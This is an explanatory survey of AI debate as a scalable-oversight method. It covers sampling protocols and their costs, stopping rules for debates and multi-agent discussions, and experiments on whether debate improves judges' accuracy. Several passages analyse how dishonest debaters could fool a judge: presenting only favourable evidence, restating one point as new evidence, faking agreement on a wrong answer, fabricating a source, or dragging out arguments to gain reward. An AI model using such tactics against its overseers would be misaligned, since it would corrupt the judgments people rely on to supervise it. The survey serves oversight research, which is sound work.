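The protocol requires everyone to agree on the combining rule in advance, and people must be able to see easily that each split follows it. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has done a social science project and says that a statistical assumption in it is justified. They suppose that we would believe this if most correct, published papers supported the assumption. Bob can test whether they do by sampling papers, but he can't dispute whether a majority of papers is a good reason to accept the assumption.

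### 293 clean passes

One pass proves little. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a false claim gets through a pass up to 63 times out of 64. The judge can repeat the debate, however, and the chance that a false claim survives m passes is at most

(1 − 1/ρ^d)^m.

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this falls below 1% at m = 293. The designer can therefore write down a complete stopping rule before hearing any argument: reject the answer at the first pass Alice fails, or accept it after 293 clean passes. Allowing a 5% risk would reduce the number of passes to 191.

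Splitting each claim into 99 subclaims at three levels gives 970,299 final questions, so 293 is a large reduction. The size of the reduction depends almost entirely on how much room for error Alice's argument leaves. In the table, every split has the same form at all three levels.

| Alice's argument | ρ | Passes for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| A majority is needed, and all 99 agree | 1.98 | 34 |
| A majority is needed, and 66 of 99 agree | 3.88 | 268 |
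| A majority is needed, and 50 of 99 agree | 50 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 are needed | 99 | about 4.5 million |

In the third row, checking everything would be quicker. Alice relies on 50 papers at each level, which makes 125,000 final questions, and a person who answered them all would be certain to find a lie.

The limit on ρ makes honest debaters lose some debates they should win. With a limit of 4, the smallest majority Alice can rely on is 66 of 99. If 65 papers support the claim, ρ is 65/16, or 4.06, and she loses immediately even though the claim is true by the agreed standard. A designer can raise the limit to 5, but a three-level debate then needs 574 passes instead of 293.

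The 99% is the chance of catching a false claim, not the chance that an accepted claim is true. If half of Alice's claims of this kind are true, about 99% of those that pass will be true, but if only one in 100 is true, about half of those that pass may be false.

The rule can also fail an honest Alice if people make random mistakes. If a person answers wrongly 1% of the time, she will fail at least one of the 293 passes about 95% of the time. The theorem avoids this problem because it defines the human answer as correct. In practice, the judge would need to ask several people, or repeat a question, before treating a mismatch as proof of a lie.

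In the model, Bob can predict human answers, so he can run the passes himself and call in a person only when he expects a mismatch. The 293 passes would then mostly require computing time, but a clean record would depend on Bob's honesty and how well he predicts those answers.

### Could a cleverer protocol ask less?

Li and colleagues prove that it couldn't ask much less, under certain assumptions. They combine the judge and an honest Bob into one checker, who sees the whole tree of subclaims, may choose each question after hearing the last answer, and may talk to Alice as much as they like. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the human answers are, needs at least

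(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

answers. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and 99% reliability, this comes to 63. The protocol's 293 is between four and five times as many, so the bound leaves some room for improvement, but it rules out a method whose cost grows much more slowly than ρ^d.

The proof reverses the role of Bob's weights, weighting each final question by how likely the checker is to ask it. If the checker asks m questions in all, it looks into some sensitive block of final questions with probability at most m/ρ^d. If people answered every question in that block the other way, the right verdict would be the opposite, but a checker who asked nothing in the block would hear the same answers and give the same verdict.

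The count includes both the questions that people answer and Bob's own predictions of human answers. Doubly-efficient debate can settle the same tree by asking a person one question, but only because its honest debater works through the entire tree first. For the tree with 99 subclaims at each of three levels, that debater might have to make almost a million predictions.

The bound assumes that all the final questions are different. If an argument had 99 essential parts and all of them depended on the same question, one answer would settle it. The bound also treats human judgment as a black box, so the checker can learn what people think only by asking, and can't use one answer to predict the next. Real questions overlap, and someone who rejects one paper for a faulty method will probably reject others that use it. A protocol that exploited such patterns could get below the bound, though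 it would depend on the patterns being real. Li and colleagues also leave open whether Bob could do better by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, an ability their protocol ignores.

### Is Bob necessary?

A short program could do Bob's job in this protocol, since he only calculates weights and draws lots. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi propose protocols with no second debater, in which a single prover has to convince the judge. They point out that debate needs two models with equal abilities, suitable incentives and at least one truthful participant, and they doubt that developers can count on all of this.

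No protocol in which the judge checks only a sample of the human answers can work for every computation that relies on them. If the result depends on all of the answers being right and the answers follow no pattern, the judge has to check each one. Chen and colleagues, who credit the proof of this limit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, therefore look at two kinds of computation to which it does not apply.

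The first kind is robust, which means that the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question and answer. She then sends the judge a hash of the record, a short code that prevents her from changing it later, and uses an existing cryptographic method to prove that the recorded answers lead to the result she claims. This proof takes the answers as given, so it requires no human judgment. The judge then picks 2/ε places in the record at random, and people answer those questions.

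If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. With ε = 10%, a judge who checks 20 answers has at most a 12% chance of missing every wrong one. Checking 44 brings this below 1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the computation, and errors can't multiply across levels because there are no levels. The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited one could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a version that works against unlimited provers, but it needs more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

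The two approaches are closely related in the example of 99 papers that split 66 to 33. If the majority is false, at least 17 of the 99 answers are wrong. A judge who samples from all 99 needs 25 checks for a 99% chance of finding a wrong answer. Bob needs only 16, because he samples from the 66 that Alice is relying on. Li and colleagues describe the robustness condition as a special case of theirs, with equal weight on every part.

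The larger difference is what has to be fixed beforehand. The single prover needs an exact description of the entire computation and has to carry all of it out. The computation must also be robust for every question it might receive, so one close vote breaks the promise. In the debate, Alice can make up her splits as she goes, and Bob tests the sensitivity of each one when it appears. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the judge has no description of the task, which is usually the case when people want an AI system to do something they can't do themselves.

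The second kind of computation may depend on every answer, but the answers must be values of a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all her questions and another that encodes all the answers. The judge picks a random point, reads the encoded question and answer there, and checks the pair with a single query. As in the proof of IP = PSPACE, this random check is almost certain to expose a false answer.

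Chen and colleagues suggest using this for a large database such as the web, since there is a standard way to extend a table of data to a polynomial. But the random point will usually fall between the real entries, where the value depends on the whole table, so somebody trustworthy has to compute it. Human judgment has no known extension of this kind, and a random point would correspond to a question that nobody could understand or answer.

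Robustness is therefore the more promising route for human judgment. Chen and colleagues suggest creating it by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This helps against careless mistakes, but not against shared misconceptions. Chen and colleagues haven't yet tested which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

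## When should the judge stop the debate?

The protocol by Li and colleagues has a built-in stopping point, such as 293 clean passes, because the designer can calculate how much evidence each pass provides. Nobody can calculate that when people or models argue in ordinary prose, so these debates need another rule. The simplest is a fixed number of rounds. Researchers have also let the judge choose when to stop, ended debates when the speakers agree or the verdict stays the same, and used statistical tests.

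### A price for each round

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge decided when to stop. The debates, held at New York University, were about difficult questions on science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge hadn't. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge said how likely each answer was, then either asked for another round or ended the debate. The probabilities the judge gave after the final round became the verdict.

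The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0. A judge who continues twice and then gives the right answer 90% scores −0.25, while one who gives it 10% scores −3.42. Scores counted towards a leaderboard but didn't affect pay. Without a charge for length, judges could have kept going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. The debaters paid no such charge, because a debater who expected to lose would then have had a reason to lose quickly.

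Under the formula, a judge who is 80% sure should ask for another round if it is likely to make them about 82.5% sure or better. A judge who is 99.5% sure should stop, because even a round certain to reveal the truth would gain only 0.045, less than the penalty for holding it.

Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right in 74% of those 96 sessions. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is not a significant difference.

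A round of human debate gave the judge 0.09 bits of information on average, more than the 0.05-bit scoring penalty for each round. In the other three conditions, a round gave 0.01 bits or less. Judges in those conditions would have scored better on average by answering 50% and stopping immediately.

Judges often stopped too early. In a quarter of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had just switched sides and stopped before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations. That seems sensible, but the evidence is thin because there were only about two dozen wrong verdicts. The researchers also didn't analyze the right verdicts in the same way, so we don't know how often judges stopped just as early and were right.

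Overconfidence makes the problem worse. The scoring rule encourages judges to report their probabilities honestly, but it can't make those probabilities accurate. When judges of human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Suppose a judge is 99.5% sure of an answer that has an 88% chance of being right. The judge would expect learning the truth to raise their score by less than the penalty for one more round, when on average it would raise it by enough to cover 18 rounds.

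Judges can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied how people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges who held mainstream views and stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate. Stopping once the judge felt sure would have ended some of these sessions sooner because the judge had become more confident in a wrong answer.

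### Do extra rounds help?

Most research on stopping rules comes from a different set-up called multi-agent debate. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They stop when they agree, or they vote at the end. No model is assigned a side or rewarded for winning, and there is often no judge. The purpose is to get a better answer from the group, whereas debate before a judge is meant to help someone supervise debaters who may be dishonest.

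In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether discussion improved on an immediate vote. Groups of five copies of a small model answered seven sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Model | Vote with no discussion | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
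| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The effect of discussion varied by subject, which the averages don't show. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic was 99% with a vote but 67% after three rounds of discussion, while discussion helped slightly with medicine.

Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a simple model. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers and adds 1 to the matching weight for each. If each answer is also 60% likely to be right, on average three will be right and two wrong. The new weights are then 9 and 6, which is still 60%. The belief may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but its expected value stays the same from round to round, which makes it a martingale. The result holds if each agent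 reads answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer matches its own.

A standard theorem about martingales then implies that no stopping rule can improve the average either. An agent's expected belief in the right answer is still 60% under any rule. In this model, a stopping rule can only save work or pick out questions that the group shouldn't answer.

The result depends on agents counting answers without weighing the reasons for them. Debate before a judge relies on the hope that false arguments will be easier to rebut than true ones, so that extra rounds favour the truth. Choi and colleagues tested an artificial version of this by fixing an agent's answer as soon as it was right, and Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. Nobody could use this method in practice, since it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows that extra rounds can help when agents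 are more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones.

### When everyone agrees

Agreement is an obvious signal that a group has finished. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often the agreed answer is wrong. Three different models discussed ten-option multiple-choice questions for up to four rounds. In law, 32.1% of the answers they agreed on before the last round were wrong. Across eight subjects, the models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and they ended up unanimous on a wrong answer for 23.9% of these.

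Wang and colleagues propose stopping only when a single option remains plausible. They use a method called conformal prediction, which needs a set of similar questions with known answers.

1. The models discuss the known questions, and each gives a probability for every option. The researchers average these probabilities across the models.
2. They find a cut-off that the right answer reaches in about 95% of these questions.
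3. For a new question, they keep every option whose average probability reaches the cut-off.
4. If one option is left, the system gives that answer. Otherwise it passes the question to a person, along with any options that remain.

In maths, the cut-off in the last round was 26%, which usually left one option. In law, the models often gave the right answer a probability near zero, so the cut-off was 0.3% and about seven of the ten options stayed on the list.

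| Subject | Settled by agreement | Wrong | Settled by the conformal rule | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 97.8% | 5.1% | 98.2% | 5.4% |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 17.4% | 52.6% | 4.5% |
| Law | 87.7% | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.0% |

The error rates cover questions settled before the last round. The conformal rule reduces errors mainly by leaving questions to a person, including almost 94% of those in law. In maths it makes no real difference. By the last round, the models had agreed on a wrong answer 586 times. The conformal rule caught 81.9% of those cases by keeping more than one option. A much simpler rule, flagging every answer with an average probability below 95%, would have caught 79.4%.

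The conformal rule guarantees that, if new questions resemble the known ones, the right answer will be on the list at least 95% of the time, whatever the quality of the models' probabilities. But the guarantee applies only to a round that the designer picks in advance. It doesn't cover someone who looks after every round and stops when one option is left. If the list omits the right answer 5% of the time in each of four rounds, the chance that at least one of them omits it could be as high as 20%.

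Even in a fixed round, the guarantee applies to all questions taken together, so the omissions could be concentrated among those with one option left, the only ones the system answers by itself.

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, stop the discussion when the spread of answers is small enough. They measure the spread by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

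where pᵢ is the share of agents who give answer i. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees. The threshold rises with the number of agents and the number of options. With three agents and four options it is about 0.69 bits, and a two-to-one split has 0.92 bits, so only unanimity ends the discussion. With seven agents and ten options the threshold is about 2.08 bits. If three agents then back one answer, two back another and the last two each have their own, the entropy is 1.84 bits and the discussion stops without a majority.

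When seven copies of the small model Phi-4 debated ten-option questions, this rule gave 45.0% accuracy, and the agents wrote about 3,150 tokens (word fragments) per question. Stopping at the first majority gave 43.2% accuracy and used 4,801 tokens. Running all five rounds and choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence gave 42.4% and used 9,953. The test had only 100 questions, and accuracy varied by two or three points between runs, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in text than for the gain in accuracy.

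Neither agreement nor entropy carries over directly to debate before a judge. If the rules assign opposite sides, the debaters never agree, and the spread of their answers never changes. A designer could instead measure agreement among several judges, though judges who share a misconception would agree on the wrong verdict. The conformal method is easier to adapt, since the judge's probabilities can replace the average of the models' probabilities. The designer would have to recalibrate it whenever training changed how the debaters argue, because new debates would no longer resemble those used for calibration.

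### Wald's test

A judge can also keep a running total of the evidence. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test does this for a choice between two hypotheses. After each observation, the judge multiplies the odds by how much more likely that observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. The test ends when the odds pass a limit in either direction.

Suppose that either Alice or Bob is right, that the odds start even, and that the judge accepts a 5% chance of error whichever of them is right. The upper limit is then

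0.95 / 0.05 = 19,

and the lower limit is 1/19. Suppose also that each turn favours one of the debaters, and that it favours the one who is right two times in three. A turn in Alice's favour is then twice as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so it doubles the odds on her. A turn in Bob's favour halves them. Four net turns in her favour give odds of 16 to 1, which isn't enough. Five give 32 to 1, so the judge stops when either debater is five turns ahead. The verdict is right 32 times out of 33, or 97% of the time, and the debate takes about 14 turns on average.

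This calculation assumes that every turn brings new evidence. Suppose instead that Alice makes one point, which has a two in three chance of favouring the right side, and then rephrases it four times. If the judge counts all five turns as separate evidence, the odds reach 32 to 1 and the debate stops. The judge puts the chance of error at 3%, but it is actually one in three.

Debates that repeat the same evidence look unusually clear. If every turn repeats the first, all debates end after five turns. If each turn brings new evidence, only about 14% do, because the evidence usually points both ways for a while. A debate can therefore end quickly because the evidence is strong or because there is very little of it.

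*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies Wald's test to discussions among three leading models from different companies. The models answered school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU). After each round, a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how closely the three positions matched. Morandi had already used 40 questions with known answers from each benchmark to estimate which scores were typical of right and wrong conclusions. The test could stop the discussion at any round up to the eighth. The table compares this method with an immediate vote and with a fixed five rounds on both benchmarks.

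| Rule | Maths accuracy | Model calls | Exam accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate vote | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

The test nearly always stopped the maths debates after one round, but it let the debates on exam questions run to the eighth round 99.5% of the time. The average agreement score on the exam questions was 0.93 when the models were right and 0.95 when they were wrong, so it was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, and the immediate vote used the least compute on both benchmarks.

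Morandi sees the exam result as a useful warning that the agreement score carries no information. That is fair, but the calibration sets were very small. At these accuracy rates, 40 exam questions would produce two or three wrong conclusions and 40 maths problems fewer than one, so Morandi had very little data on wrong conclusions.

Morandi also simulated debates in which each score partly repeats the one before. With a correlation of 0.6 between successive scores, the error rates rose from under 2% to about 7%, above the 5% target. This is a milder version of the problem with Alice's repeated point. Morandi didn't test agents who try to fool the rule, but notes that they could end a discussion quickly by appearing to agree on a wrong answer.

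Debaters can win by exploiting the judge's stopping rule. Wald's test is designed for observations that nobody has selected, but debaters choose what the judge sees. Alice may have found ten facts, four for her and six against, and present only the four. To use the test, the judge has to estimate how likely she would have been to find four such facts if she were wrong. The judge also has to recognise when two arguments rest on the same evidence, which an opponent can point out if the debate lasts long enough.

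### Stopping and deciding

In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a moderator model to decide when a discussion should end and what the final answer should be. Two debaters discuss a question for up to five rounds. After each round, the moderator reads their latest responses and either lets them continue or stops them and gives an answer. In training, the moderator earned a point for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer, or for continuing when neither did. It earned another point for a correct final answer, and up to one more for using the required format.

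Hu and colleagues then tested the two skills separately, with Llama-3.1-8B as both debaters and moderator.

| What the trained moderator did | School maths | Yes-or-no reasoning | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the debate and chose the answer | 83.8% | 72.0% | 67.2% |
| Only stopped it, with a vote at the end | 79.4% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
| Only chose the answer, after three rounds | 81.8% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
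| Neither (an untrained moderator did both) | 79.8% | 68.8% | 61.6% |

On these three benchmarks, stopping the debate at a better time helped little without a better way of choosing the answer. On the 500 exam questions, a right answer had appeared in 385 cases by the time the untrained moderator stopped the debate, but the moderator then gave a wrong answer in 77 of them. The trained moderator stopped sooner, when a right answer had appeared in only 351 cases, but it gave a wrong answer in just 15 of those. It answered 336 questions correctly, compared with 308 for the untrained moderator.

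The moderator would learn nothing useful from the reward for stopping in debates like those of Michael and colleagues, where one debater always defends the right answer. The right answer is available from the beginning, so the moderator would earn the point by stopping immediately. A judge in such a debate needs a reason to wait until they can tell which answer is right. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule provides one by rewarding the probability the judge places on the right answer. It also deducts points for each extra round.

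### When the verdict stops changing

A judge could also stop once further argument no longer changes the verdict. Bilgin and colleagues tested a short version of this, in which GPT-5-mini scored the arguments for each answer after the first and second rounds. If the same answer led both times, the debate ended with that answer. With three Phi-4 debaters and four-option exam questions, accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 60.4% for stopping at the first majority. But GPT-5-mini is much stronger than Phi-4 and may have known more of the answers itself. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether waiting for a stable verdict helps, or about how well the method works when the judge knows less than the debaters.

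In one of Morandi's simulations, stopping when the agreement score changed by no more than 0.05 was no better than tossing a coin. Each simulated score was drawn independently, so two similar scores in a row were a coincidence. Real verdicts depend on earlier ones, but a verdict can stay the same because the judge has heard everything important, the debaters are repeating themselves, or the judge is ignoring new arguments.

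Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), aims for a settled belief. One model, the market maker, predicts what a person will think at the end of a discussion. A second model, the arguer, writes whatever will move the person's opinion furthest from that prediction. The market maker then predicts again, taking the new argument into account. Suppose it first predicts that the person will give a claim a 60% chance. The arguer finds an objection that would lower this to 30%, then a reply to the objection that would raise it to 75%. The process stops if nothing the arguer can write would move the person's opinion from 75%.

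After training, developers would drop the arguer and use the market maker's predictions as answers. Hubinger compares these predictions to a market price. If traders could make money by changing the chance of an event, a steady price would suggest they had no profitable way left to change it. Similarly, a steady prediction suggests that no argument the arguer could find would change the person's mind. The procedure is meant to account for every argument that might persuade the person, rather than just the best case for each of two answers, as in a debate.

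A steady prediction can still be false. If someone is certain that heavy objects fall faster in a vacuum and rejects every explanation, the market maker will correctly predict that they will keep believing it. The prediction will also settle if a decisive argument exists but the arguer can't find it. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may persuade people more than true ones, and hopes that cross-examining the arguer would help. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and calls it a potentially robust alternative to debate because it relies on an equilibrium of incentives. But an equilibrium only means that nobody gains by moving the belief, which can also happen when the belief is false and nobody can change it.

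The arguer may also have a reason to delay. Suppose the question is how many of 100 coin tosses came up heads, and the arguer earns one point for each unit it moves the person's estimate. Revealing all the tosses at once earns about four points on average. Revealing them one at a time moves the estimate by half a unit each time, which earns 50 points in total. Hubinger therefore requires an arguer that cares only about its next step, and would use the market maker to help check this.

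A commenter on the post pointed out another drawback of market making. In a debate, the judge only has to decide which side is right about a disputed point, but in market making the person has to reach the answer from the arguments. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 numbers and the person can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, the halving game would take ten rounds. In market making, the person can't accept a step because no opponent disputed it, so they have to see about 1,000 additions. Letting the arguments cite the market maker's predictions would shorten this, but two false predictions could then support each other. For example, the person might accept that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2.

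### When the debaters choose

In some protocols the debaters themselves end the debate, by resigning or declining to pay for another round, so their interests affect how much evidence the judge hears.

Suppose again that each turn brings new evidence and favours the right side two times in three. If Alice could end the debate whenever she liked, she would stop as soon as she was one turn ahead. With no limit on length, she would get ahead at some point in half of the debates where she was wrong. Giving Bob the same power would make things worse, because the first turn would always decide the verdict.

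Letting the debate end only when a debater gives up is safer, but the result then depends on how persistent each debater is. If both give up only when they are five turns behind, the right side wins 97% of the time, as in Wald's test. But suppose Bob gives up as soon as he is one turn behind, perhaps because each turn is more of a burden for him. Alice then wins 98% of the debates in which she is right and 49% of those in which she is wrong. If each debater is equally likely to be right at the start, Alice is right in two thirds of the debates she wins, and Bob is right in 97% of those he wins.

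The judge can look at the evidence instead of counting a resignation as proof. When Bob gives up after falling one turn behind, the odds are 2 to 1 in Alice's favor, and the judge can report those odds or ask for more evidence. The calculation is harder if Bob knows things that the judge doesn't. He may have resigned because he saw that the remaining evidence is against him, which is a good reason to believe Alice, or because he didn't think another turn was worth the effort.

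## Does hearing a debate make a judge more accurate?

Researchers have checked judges' verdicts against known answers in thousands of debates between people or ordinary language models, without training the debaters for the task. Judges' accuracy after a debate means little on its own, so the experiments also measure how accurate judges are without one. The judge may instead answer alone, hear a single consultant or read a single critique, and debate's advantage depends heavily on which of these the researchers choose. It also depends on whether the judge lacks a text that contains the answer or has all the information but lacks the skill to check it.

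### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and each picked up to three short quotes as evidence. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose an answer. Workers who saw the quotes did better than workers who had only the story, but adding the arguments did not help further.

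Neither argument replied to the other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges who had the quotes and up to five minutes with the story chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read both rounds of arguments chose it 72.2% of the time. The difference was not significant.

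These judges could search the story themselves. Michael and colleagues withheld the story from their judges, who were more accurate after human debates than after consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same setup with language models as debaters. The debaters argued for three rounds, and software marked which of their quotes came from the story.

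| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The people judging these debates tended to be underconfident, unlike the overconfident judges in the debates of Michael and colleagues. Judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. Letting the judge ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy. When judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the honest debater had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotes.

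Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This is some of the best evidence for the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when debaters cite quotes that anyone can verify.

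The judges in this experiment lacked only information. A model that could read the whole story got 92.5% of the questions right, so a developer who can give the judge the text should do that. Debate worked as a search, with each side looking for passages that helped its case. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quote checker, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story, and the judge would have had no way of knowing.

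### When nothing is hidden

People supervising a very capable AI system may have every relevant document and still be unable to follow its reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this situation in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used nine sets of questions. In six of them, on subjects such as maths, science and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

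On the three sets with a hidden article, debate again helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, though judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On the text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself.

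Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models because developers tune them to answer questions directly. If so, debate might help people more than it helps models, and a later experiment suggests it does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but brought weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

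### A consultant who has to lie

Debate looks much better when compared with consultancy, which it beat on every task Kenton and colleagues tried. But in these experiments the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time that answer was wrong.

Julian Michael explains this choice in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Consultancy stands in for the usual way of training on human ratings, where the person rating an answer hears only one side. Because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who guesses will score 50% in both consultancy and debate, which makes the two scores easy to compare.

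But a trusting judge is bound to do badly in consultancy. Michael says that the model judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, because the consultant is right in only half the sessions and the judge disagrees in only 10%. Debate avoids this problem because the judge can't believe both debaters. Part of its advantage over consultancy may therefore come simply from the judge hearing both answers defended.

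Double consultancy tests this possibility by having two consultants defend opposite answers without seeing what the other writes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment with trained debaters in which judges got 82.2% of the easier questions right after double consultancy and 82.5% after debate. On the harder questions, they got 62.0% right after double consultancy and 65.7% after debate.

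A system in ordinary use would also normally argue for the answer it thinks is right. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, it chose correctly 84% of the time on text questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Judges agreed with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, one debater chose an answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges rejected many more of the wrong choices than they did after open consultancy, but also more of the right ones. Their overall accuracy was no better, and sometimes it was worse.

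Two judges with similar overall accuracy can catch very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 840 are right. A judge who accepts every answer is 84% accurate but catches no mistakes. Another judge, who accepts 756 of the right answers and rejects 80 of the 160 wrong ones, is 83.6% accurate and catches half the mistakes. If developers use the verdicts as rewards in training, the second judge is probably more useful, because the first would reward every mistake the system makes.

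### A critic for code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, designed their experiment around this problem. One model, the proposer, writes an answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the answer and agrees or disagrees with it. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is right. The experiment compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. In both setups, the judge sees the full problem and the answer.

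The questions were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into another. Hidden tests or an exact solution determine whether each answer is right.

Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. For either kind of answer,

F1 = 2c / (2c + e),

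where c is the number of answers of that kind that the judge labelled correctly. The number e counts mistakes of both sorts: answers of that kind that the judge missed, and other answers that the judge mistook for that kind. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge who accepts everything gets 0.91 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.46. The judge who catches half the mistakes gets 0.90 and 0.49, an average of 0.70.

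The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points out of 100. The last two columns come from a review of transcripts and show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the answer independently.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
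| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains are statistically significant for the first three pairs but not for the other two, though a gain of three to five points could easily have gone undetected in this experiment.

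Macro-F1 can also mislead, because random rejections can raise it. If the judge who accepts everything began rejecting 16% of answers at random, its score would rise from 0.46 to 0.50. A critic might therefore produce part of a gain just by making the judge more suspicious. But a judge who is only more suspicious would also reject more right answers, and in the three successful pairs the share of right answers rejected hardly changed, while debate cut the share of wrong answers accepted by 7.3 to 10 points. Plain accuracy rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points in these pairs.

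The critic helped different judges in different ways. The share of wrong answers that Qwen3.5-35B accepted was 35 percentage points lower when it saw the critic's opening statement with the answer than when it saw the answer alone. Opus 4.5 had been too harsh, rejecting solutions it couldn't have found itself. With the critic's opening statement, the share of right answers it accepted rose by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it accepted also rose, by 8.5 points.

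These scores also depend on whether the answer key is correct. In earlier experiments on a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, judges who heard a debate accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. When Elasky and colleagues audited the 1,140 tasks, they found problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, which gives ten dates for 1 to 10 January, but its tests accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote correct programs and the judge approved them, but the tests marked them wrong.

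### What the critic has to add

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them, and the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer.

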